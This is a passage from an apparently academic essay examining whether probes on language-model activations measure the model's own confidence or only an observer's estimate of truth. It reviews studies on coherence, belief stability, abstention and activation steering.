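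When an article changed the forecaster's stated probability, information from that article was present in the activations and the model used it. This doesn't show that the model used the probe's own summary of the information, or that it held a confidence equal to the probe's score. Liu and colleagues had already noted that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the probed feature.

A language model can give a wrong answer even when a probe can find the right one in its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple", continued with filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", continued with more filler and then asked for KEY1. In one run with a filler length of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word 20% of the time. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the last layer's activations from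 the trials in which the model had picked a wrong word from about 50 candidates. The probe identified the right word in 74% of these trials, against about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39%. In a harder task, where one key received several values and the question asked for the first, the corresponding figures were 35% and 12%.

Karim and colleagues describe the right word as present but not used. They measure available and used information with mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Available information is what the activations provide about the right word, and used information is what the model's choice provides about it. With 50 equally likely words, knowing the right one provides log 50, or 3.91, units of information. The model's accuracy among the candidate words was 25.5%, and they calculate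 from this that its choices carried at least 0.45 units. The same formula gives 2.32 units for the probe, but they treat this as a rough guide because it comes only from trials the model got wrong.

This definition of use depends only on the final choice. It gives exactly 0 for the model that answered yes to every conclusion, because a constant answer carries no information. Yet the validity of a conclusion did affect the difference between "YES" and "NO" in that model's output distribution, so information can influence the output probabilities without changing the answer.

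Decoding "apple" doesn't establish that the model was confident in "apple", either. The word is in the prompt, so a probe could find it if the activations merely preserved the prompt's words. The model probably does more than store the word, though. A probe on a middle layer was right only 8% of the time, so the later layers must have made the right word much easier to extract. When the researchers copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while the layers' other main components tended to spoil it. This is evidence that the model retrieves the right word and that something else then outweighs it.

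The choice of trials gives the probe another advantage. Its data include only trials the model got wrong, so it can learn from the labels that the model's preferred word is never correct. Suppose the model gives "banana" a probability of 0.6 and "apple" 0.4 on each of these trials. A probe that learned to pick the second choice would be right every time. The model would still be more confident in "banana", and it would have had no information showing that its first choice was wrong on this trial.

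## Which standards for machine belief separate the two readings?

A probe can recover the right answer from a model's activations even when the model is more confident in a wrong one. An observer who wants to know what the model believes therefore needs some standard besides how well the probe predicts truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as belief-like. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three requirements for activations to count as representing a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun.

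| Requirement | Proposed by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Herrmann and Levinstein | The values read from the activations are mostly right on claims the model should know |
| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | The values obey the rules of logic or probability, including for combined sentences |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects |
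| Use | both | The model draws on the representation to produce its output |
| Information | Harding | The activations carry information about the property |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | The activations can get the property wrong |

Herrmann and Levinstein treat each of their four requirements as a matter of degree. They don't claim that any one is enough, and they think calling a representation a belief is more helpful the better it meets all four. Testing whether the model uses the representation takes experiments on the model itself. For each of the other three, we can ask whether an observer's estimate could meet the requirement even if the model had no corresponding confidence.

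### Accuracy and the principle of charity

An observer's estimate easily meets the accuracy requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein want degrees of belief to do well on a strictly proper score, and the observer fits her probe by minimising such a score. They also suggest adding claims that the model couldn't know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", as a kind of calibration test. A probe could pass this test too, by assigning 0.5 to all such claims. Harding's information requirement is even easier to meet, since the activations only have to carry some information about truth.

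Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. If a model is good at geography, a state that marks "Paris is in France" as false can hardly be the reason. They also appeal to the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended for people. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is usually right about them. Without that assumption, she could not connect his words to the world or work out any of his beliefs, including the false ones.

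Another philosopher, David Lewis, proposed a version of the principle that also attributes to the speaker the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. On that version, a model's beliefs would have to be reasonable rather than true. Herrmann and Levinstein see the appeal, because developers control a model's evidence and could train it into terrible beliefs. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. They call the focus on true beliefs a "pragmatic starting point" and hope to extend a method that reliably identifies true beliefs to systematically false ones.

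Charity is a good reason to reject a candidate that fails the accuracy test, but it gives little support to a truth probe that passes. Suppose a speaker says "plim" on fifty rainy days, and an interpreter concludes that it means rain. One dry day, a sprinkler wets the window and he says "plim" again. The interpreter can conclude that he is mistaken, because he chose the word himself and is still using it the same way. But the observer fitted the probe to give true statements high scores. When it gives a false statement a high score, the observer can't tell whether the model is mistaken or the probe is.

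To extend the method to false beliefs, the observer would need a reason to think that the probe still reads the same state when the model is wrong. Accuracy on settled claims can't provide that reason, because she picks claims on which she expects the model's beliefs to be true.

Herrmann and Levinstein exclude sentences such as "humans have free will" from the test because nobody can label them with confidence. Among the remaining sentences, truth largely coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe may have found one of these properties instead of truth.

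Levinstein and Herrmann had already found this problem in a 2024 paper on the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. The original data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences. The early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to plain city sentences failed in a similar way.

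### Coherence

If a model has a credence of 0.9 in "Paris is in France", coherence requires a credence of 0.1 in "Paris is not in France". If it also has a credence of 0.7 in "Proust was a French author", its credence that both claims are true must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. It can't be higher because both can be true only if the Proust claim is, and it can't be lower because the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the claims are independent, its credence in both should be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Herrmann and Levinstein also require a model to have the same credence in different wordings of one claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

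A list of correct truth values satisfies all of these rules. It gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, so the values of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1, and a conjunction gets 1 exactly when both its parts do. Anyone could compile such a list from an encyclopaedia without running a language model, so the list's coherence is not evidence about a model's confidence.

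Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point by noting that the list of sentences true in some other possible world is just as coherent. Weighted averages of such lists are coherent too. If one list has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, a sentence true only on the first gets a probability of 0.6. Every coherent set of probabilities for a finite number of sentences is such a weighted average. Coherence therefore shows that the probabilities could be someone's weighting of the possibilities, but it doesn't show whose weighting they are.

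Coherence is still a real test for a probe, because the probe reads different activations for a sentence and for its negation. A person who gives a claim 0.8 on certain evidence should give its negation 0.2 on the same evidence. Nothing in the usual way of fitting a probe ties the two scores together like this, and both can be calibrated without adding up to 1. Suppose the negations of two groups of sentences all produce the same activations:

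| Sentences | Number | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Negations of both groups | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |

Every score matches the fraction of sentences that are true. But the scores for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2.

If a probe is coherent without being forced to be, the activations hold information about plain and negated sentences in a form that one set of weights can read correctly. This may well be because the model has processed the word "not". But coherence doesn't show that the model has a degree of confidence, since a probe that read off the truth perfectly would be just as coherent.

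The observer can also impose coherence herself by replacing each score with the average of that score and 1 minus the negation's score. The sentences in group 1 would then get (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 and their negations 0.3, with no change in the language model. In 2022, Burns and colleagues built coherence into the fitting. Their method uses no truth labels and rewards a probe for giving a sentence and its negation scores that add up to 1 and aren't both near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, their probes' scores fit this pattern closely but separated true sentences from false ones barely better than chance.

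### Testing the model's own probabilities

Researchers can also test the coherence of the probabilities in a model's output, without a probe. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, for the probabilities of events such as rain or cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

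P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer, and the errors resembled those that people make.

A model that fails a coherence test may still have coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths discuss one explanation of how this could happen. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities but pulls each towards 0.5 when it answers, so that a probability θ comes out as 0.8θ + 0.1. If A has a probability of 0.5, "B but not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.7, the answers are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.10.

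In *Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (September 2026), Li, He and Li ran a similar test on TypeSafe's Jev, a system that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a hypothesis may follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They also put these questions to the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

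| | Jev | Qwen, answer probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev comes closest to coherence on these pairs, but its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. When a single question offers all three labels, the answer format makes its probabilities add up to 1, so that total is not evidence of coherent confidence.

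Qwen's answer probabilities favour "no" too often, while its stated probabilities err towards "yes". If both are meant to express the same underlying confidence, at least one distorts it. Li, He and Li conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how one obtains the probability, and not only from the model's underlying judgement.

The test has an advantage over accuracy for telling the two readings apart, because it doesn't require knowing which label is correct. A true answer therefore scores no better than a false one, and a model could be wrong about every item and still pass.

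### Coherence around a mistake

Coherence would tell an observer more if she tested it around a model's mistakes, where its own confidence and an accurate estimate of the truth come apart. Suppose a model repeatedly answers that a certain composer was born in Prague, although he was born in Vienna, and that it knows Franz Kafka was born in Prague. If it has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, coherence commits it to further errors:

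| Statement | Correct truth value | Credence that fits the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The composer was born in Prague. | 0 | 0.9 |
| The composer was not born in Prague. | 1 | 0.1 |
| The composer was born in Vienna. | 1 | at most 0.1 |
| The composer was born in the same city as Kafka. | 0 | about 0.9 |

To run the test, an observer would fit a probe to statements on other subjects and then apply it to these four without refitting it. If the scores resembled the last column, the probe would be following the model's mistake coherently, but it would be very inaccurate. With 0.1 for Vienna, its Brier score on the four statements would be 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by scoring everything at 0.5.

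The observer would need many of the model's mistakes, identified from its own repeated answers. Popular misconceptions would be a poor choice, because a probe that had learned to detect what most people believe would also score them as true. She should choose mistakes peculiar to one model, then fit a second probe to a model that gets the same facts right. If the second probe also scored Prague above the correct city, the likely cause would be something about the sentences, such as Prague being a plausible birthplace for a composer. If only the first probe did, she would have evidence that it was reading something specific to the model that made the mistake. She would still have to show that the model uses what the probe reads.

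The method Smolin and Wilder (2026) use in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* could supply part of this test. They give a model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collect 16 outputs, some of which are probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

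They then look for one number z between 0 and 1, for each case, that predicts all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b depend on the question. If a is 0 and b is 2, a z of 0.8 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.94. For questions that ask for a probability, the answers scatter around z itself.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's stated probabilities and predicted its decisions, or inferred z from its decisions and predicted its stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions put outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of their variation. Weaker models were much less predictable.

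The method infers z without using the true outcomes. If a model is confident that a healthy patient is ill, z is high, and the prediction succeeds if the model also recommends a test and bets on illness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty, similarly counts a model as having a belief when its answers to related questions agree, whether or not they are true. It reports that larger models pass this check more often.

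An observer could use z as a measure of confidence that doesn't come from truth labels, and compare a probe's scores with it on cases where the model is wrong. The comparison would need the same control as before, because misleading symptoms could raise both z and the probability a careful observer would assign. A high score for a healthy patient therefore wouldn't by itself show that the probe was measuring the model's confidence.

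### Uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein want one way of reading the activations to work for cities, numbers and job applicants. They call this a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to make the representation useful to people. An observer who had to find a new set of weights for every subject could read the model's beliefs only where she already had labels.

The requirement rules out some probes that rely on quirks of the observer's data. A probe fitted to cities that also works for medicines can't depend on clues found only in sentences about cities. But it could still depend on a more general clue, such as how familiar a claim is from the training text. It could also be a good general predictor of truth, as the observer's reading allows.

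A failure of uniformity also would not show that the model has no confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might keep track of truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense without a single belief-like representation. As weak evidence against uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction in the activations that separates true from false sentences about cities can differ when the sentences are negated.

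Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the observer's tools. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that an observer with a theory of where to look for each kind of sentence could read all of them by one method and count the representation as highly uniform. A model that fails the uniformity requirement could therefore pass it later without any change in its weights or activations. But whether the model has any confidence in a claim shouldn't depend on the observer's tools.

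### Misrepresentation

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can represent a word as something it isn't. On Harding's account, activations misrepresent an input when they cause the rest of the system to process it as if it had a property it lacks.

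By this standard, the activations for the false claim "The composer was born in Prague" would misrepresent it if they led the model to treat it as true. A truth probe's loss doesn't measure this kind of error because it compares the probe's scores only with truth labels. If the probe gives the claim a high score, it may have misread a model that rejects the claim or correctly read a model that accepts it. The loss is the same in both cases, since every departure from the truth counts as the probe's error.

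Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's condition redundant for belief. They argue that any model with a representation of truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. They are right that such a model could be wrong, but their argument assumes that the model has a representation of truth, which someone with only a truth probe has yet to show. Finding actual cases in which the activations misrepresent a claim and the probe reads them correctly would help show this.

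*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition for another reason, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Even if misrepresentation doesn't belong in a definition of representation, mistakes would still help show what a probe measures.

Deciding whether the activations are wrong is also difficult. Suppose the same pattern of activations occurs with true statements and with popular myths. The pattern could mean "true" and be mistaken about the myths, or it could mean "true or a popular myth" and be correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. The observer's labels specify what she wants the score to predict, but they don't determine what the pattern means for the model. According to one influential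 response, the pattern's meaning depends on its function, shaped by evolution or by a history of successful use. Applying this to a language model would require finding out what the rest of the model does with the pattern.

### Does stability add what calibration lacks?

A belief may also differ from a mere estimate in how stable it is when considered with other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) proposes a measure of this stability. It imagines a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than the claim about Paris.

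They fit a probe with three classes, true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." After calibrating the probe's scores, they treat the model as believing a statement if the most probable class is "true", disbelieving it if the class is "false", and suspending belief if it is "neither". They use the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs as a threshold.

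A second probe tests the stability of a belief P. It assigns a probability of "true" to sentences of the form "Given x, P," with one sentence for every other statement x that is not a disbelief. The stability of P is the fraction of these sentences whose probability stays above the threshold. If 170 of 200 sentences stay above it, the stability is 0.85.

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for medical statements and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability alone usually explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but adjustments of about 0.015 to 0.062 per probability were typically enough to make them coherent.

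An observer's estimate can be stable in this sense even if the model has no beliefs. The second probe learns from labels that Dies and colleagues derive from the true classes of x and P. "Given x, P" gets the label of P if x is true or neither, and "neither" if x is false. If the measure is applied to a list of correct classes, the statements that are not disbeliefs are exactly those labelled true or neither. For a true P, "Given x, P" therefore counts as true for every such x, and every belief on the list has a stability of 1 as long as the threshold is below 1.

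Low stability is also ambiguous, because the model's support for P may actually weaken when x comes first, or the second probe may perform poorly on certain sentences. The same statements tended to have unusually stable or fragile scores across different models, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements or of the measurement could explain this. They also say that calibration alone doesn't establish that the probe's probabilities are the model's credences.

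Their behavioural experiment goes further, because it uses answers that the probes were not fitted to. They paired beliefs that had similar probe probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they recorded how much the probability of its original answer had changed.

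The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and it included zero in the other 24. The researchers matched the pairs on the probe's probability but not on the probability of the model's first answer, so different starting points could account for some of the movement.

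A drop in confidence after a user questions an answer isn't necessarily a sign of weak belief either, because the question can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, and users question 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, a challenge should lower its confidence to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.82. A model with good credences would therefore change its confidence more than one that ignored the user. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires this kind of consistency over time. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests for it directly by giving models evidence in the prompt, and reports that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. As with the other coherence tests, a model with false beliefs can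 still do well on this one.

Stability could help separate the two readings if researchers studied it among mistakes. In the full sample, stability might predict movement only because less stable beliefs are more often false and models waver more over false statements. The main analysis by Dies and colleagues keeps only statements on which the model's first answer agrees with the probe, and some of these may be false statements that both classify as true. If stability also predicted movement among those false statements, differences in truth couldn't be the explanation.

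## Does the model act on the number, and how can that be tested?

A list of correct truth values can be accurate, coherent and stable with no language model behind it, but it can't meet the use condition, which requires the model to draw on a quantity when it produces its output. To count as a degree of confidence, the quantity must also affect the output in specific ways. A model that becomes more confident in a claim should answer where it would otherwise have abstained, hedge less and bet on the claim at less favorable odds, and the sizes of these changes should fit one number between 0 and 1.

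### Acting on a degree of confidence

Take a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. A model with confidence c in its answer can expect c points from giving it, so it should answer when c is above t. Suppose an experimenter alters the activations so that the model's confidence in one answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8:

| | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.8 |
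|---|---|---|
| Highest price for a bet that pays $100 | $60 | $80 |
| Decision if abstaining earns 0.5 | answer | answer |
| Decision if abstaining earns 0.7 | abstain | answer |
| Decision if abstaining earns 0.9 | abstain | abstain |
| Confidence after evidence three times as likely if the answer is correct | 0.82 | 0.92 |

In the quiz, only the decision at the 0.7 threshold changes. If the alteration had simply made the model bolder, it might have answered at 0.9 too. Models choose with some randomness, so an experimenter would measure how often they answer over many questions. The same 0.8 still has to fit the bet, the quiz and the response to new evidence. If the model paid $80 for the bet but abstained at 0.7, either the alteration hadn't changed its confidence or the model doesn't use its confidence in both tasks.

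The model's behaviour can also determine the scale of its confidence, which truth labels can't. When the observer adjusted her probe for a population with 10% true statements, its score for the same activations fell from 0.8 to 0.31. If the model keeps answering such questions until the reward for abstaining reaches about 0.8, its behaviour fits a confidence of 0.8, whichever population she assumes.

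### From "false" to "true"

In an early test from 2023, Marks and Tegmark examined whether a LLaMA-2 model uses the truth direction they had found in its activations. They gave the model a prompt that listed statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and ended with an unlabelled statement. Adding a vector along the truth direction to the activations of a false statement shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Subtracting the vector from the activations of a true statement had the opposite effect. The later layers must therefore depend on that direction, or on something else that changed along with it.

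But the label has only two values, and the push was about as large as the distance between the average true and the average false statement. A model that stored only a verdict, with no degree of confidence, would respond the same way. Its average output could also change smoothly as the push grew. If a small push flipped the verdict from false to true on 20 of 100 statements, a medium one on 50 and a large one on 90, the share of "TRUE" labels would rise from 20% to 90%, although each verdict was still either true or false.

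Experimenters have to test the same statement under several thresholds to find out whether the model acts on a degree of confidence. A model that is 70% confident should answer when abstaining earns 0.5 and abstain when it earns 0.9. A verdict of only true or false can't produce both decisions unless something else in the model supplies the degree of confidence. Abstention is therefore a better test of this than labelling.

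### Abstention in four models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

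In the first of four phases, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and recalibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores (logits) by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 other questions with known answers. In a separate run, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to state its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

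The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

The recalibrated answer probability from the first phase predicted these abstentions. An increase of 0.1 lowered GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the answer probability alone scored 0.106, against 0.019 or less for the difficulty of the question, its meaning and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. This fit is modest, but the prediction is not circular, because the researchers measured the answer probability when the model had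 no option to abstain.

Recalibration also improved the prediction. With the other predictors included, the fit for GPT-4o was 0.153 with recalibrated probabilities and 0.063 with raw ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibration gives a better reading of the model's underlying confidence. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too close to 0 and 1, and dividing by a constant (4.1 in this case) spreads them out. A logistic regression can use evenly spread values more easily, whether or not the model's own confidence is calibrated. The difference remained after the researchers put both predictors on a common scale, but that adjustment doesn't spread the raw values more evenly.

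### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

The third phase altered Gemma's activations directly. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the second-phase prompt, on questions that they didn't use in the later test. They kept only the questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each:

margin = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining.

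The researchers selected 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, balanced so that no answer position dominated. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for the small-margin questions from the average for the large-margin ones. They scaled it to 3% of the typical length of an activation vector in the layer, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations on 500 new questions.

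Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes, so steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how accurately it answered.

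All 50 questions used to build the vector had correct answers, so the vector can't simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This makes it a better candidate for representing confidence than a direction fitted to truth labels.

### Confidence or a preference for abstaining?

Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their main intermediate variable was the change in the margin, and their second was a change in policy, meaning a change in how often Gemma abstains at a given answer probability.

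One unit of steering raised the margin by 0.11, and one unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product, −0.55, is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy change accounted for 26.2%. A direct effect of −0.32, or 39%, remained, so the percentages add up to 132%. The researchers explain that effects don't sum exactly in a logistic model, but they regard the relative sizes as meaningful. They conclude that steering works mainly by moving confidence from abstaining to the answers.

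But the margin includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. Any vector that changes whether Gemma abstains must therefore change the margin, even if it doesn't change Gemma's confidence in an answer.

Suppose a vector did nothing except make the digit 5, the code for abstaining, more likely:

| | Before | After |
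|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Other three answers together | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Abstain | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Best answer's share of the four answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Gemma would switch to abstaining, and the analysis would credit the switch to a redistribution of confidence. Yet its preference among the four answers would be exactly as strong as before. The last row of the table would be a better intermediate variable, because it leaves out the abstain option. (The researchers did rescale the probabilities in this way when they compared the first two phases.)

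The same problem affects the steering vector. In the high-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-confidence group, they had 0.29 and 0.27. The best answer's lead over abstaining differs by 0.50 between the groups, of which 0.35 comes from the answers and 0.15 from the abstain option. Without the abstain option, the best answer's share of the remaining probability is about 0.73 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The vector probably carries real differences in confidence, but mixed with caution, a bias toward the fifth option or doubt that the question has a correct answer.

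*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoids part of this problem by having models answer a question first and decide later whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The activations after the answer already carried information about that decision before the prompt mentioned abstaining. In Gemma 4, steering along either the stated-confidence direction or the answer-probability direction changed abstention, even after removing the part it shared with the other direction. Neither signal therefore seems to affect abstention only through the other.

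### When the better guide to truth is the worse guide to behaviour

Kumaran and colleagues' result on stated confidence is their most informative one about the two readings. The table shows how well each of the two confidence measures ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and how well each predicted abstention in the second phase. The abstention fits also include question difficulty and the other controls.

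| Model | AUROC for correctness, answer probability | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | Fit to abstention, answer probability | Fit to abstention, stated confidence | Fit to abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

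Gemma's stated confidence was barely better than chance at ranking its answers, but it predicted Gemma's abstentions better than the answer probability did. In all four models, stated confidence and answer probability together predicted abstentions better than either did alone. This was still true after the researchers recalibrated the stated confidence on labelled answers.

An observer who wants the best guide to correctness should use the answer probability for every one of these models. If she also called it the model's confidence because it was the better guide, she would leave out something that goes with the model's decisions. What tracks truth and what drives behaviour can come apart, so success at the first is poor evidence of the second. (Stated confidence came from a separate run, so it can't itself have caused the abstentions. Some state that lies behind both is the more likely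 cause.)

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a probe to predict, from Gemma's activations just before the answer, whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was only 0.59. The part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures didn't account for predicted abstention at chance level (AUROC 0.51). But the same activations contained other information about abstention, and could be used to predict the part of abstention that the two measures left unexplained (AUROC 0.77).

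Gemma's abstentions thus depended on something an observer could find in its activations, but not on what the correctness probe added. That probe was weak, so a stronger one might still have found a truth signal that affects abstention.

### A truth probe in a conversation

*Not One Belief* follows a correctness probe through a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, and a probe learned to predict from the model's activations which answers were correct. The user then asked the model to answer again, and the same probe scored the new answers without retraining.

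On the 81 answers that were wrong both times, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average. Some of the rise came from testing the probe on questions it had been fitted to, but the score still rose by 0.32 on questions it hadn't seen. Over all 200 questions, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10. When asked whether its own answer was true, the model gave "true" almost the same probability as before.

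Nothing had made the wrong answers more likely to be correct. On this model, a probe fitted to truth had come to follow the answer that the model kept. That might seem to help the model's reading, since a person who repeats an answer may well be growing more committed to it. But when the user offered the option to abstain, the model took it on 94% of the persistent errors and on only 62% of the answers that had been correct both times. A rise in the score was therefore no sign that the model would stand by the answer. (The scores of the wrong answers may still have been low after rising, so the abstentions don't rule out a link between the score's level and the model's confidence.)

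There was some support for the pattern in Llama-3-8B, but it failed on unseen questions in four other models. The study also used no steering, and it explicitly does not claim that the probe's score causes the answer.

The study cites *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), which found the nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Their accuracy probe predicts how often a model answers a question correctly over repeated attempts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates. They infer that the model encodes well-calibrated uncertainty that does not show up in its text. But the probe's labels were success rates, so it could equally be giving an observer's estimate, like the probability that the darts player will hit the bullseye.

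Steering along the stated-confidence direction changed what the models stated, so that direction meets a use condition for one kind of output. The accuracy direction's high correlation does not show whether the models use it. Although the two directions are perpendicular, their readings need not be statistically independent. Activations can vary together along both, just as temperature and ice cream sales can rise together when plotted on perpendicular axes.

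### Beliefs in the activations that the model doesn't use

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates having a belief from using it. In the study, models recommend flights to a user over five rounds. In each round, the user picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model has to infer the user's preferences from these choices.

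The study compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B. One had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which applies Bayes' theorem to the user's choices. The other had learned from the flights users preferred. The first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%.

Linear probes could recover the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user from the activations of both versions, though more accurately from the first. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that the probes can't show whether these beliefs affect the recommendations. To test this, they averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the ideal assistant was most convinced that the user had a particular preference, such as for low prices. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations for a new user and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the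 ideal assistant's would have.

The version trained on the Bayesian assistant passed this check 77% of the time and the other version 52%, close to chance, when both kinds of case were weighted equally. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. In the upper layers of the Bayesian-trained version, the probes still recovered the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

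The observer could make better use of the second version's activations than the model did. When the researchers put the beliefs the probes recovered into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight, agreement rose by 9 percentage points for that version but only 2 for the one trained on the Bayesian assistant.

This test is more demanding than changing "false" to "true", because the right response to a new preference depends on which flights are on offer. But the added activations represented strong likes and dislikes, so the experiment can't show whether a slightly stronger belief would have had a slightly stronger effect.

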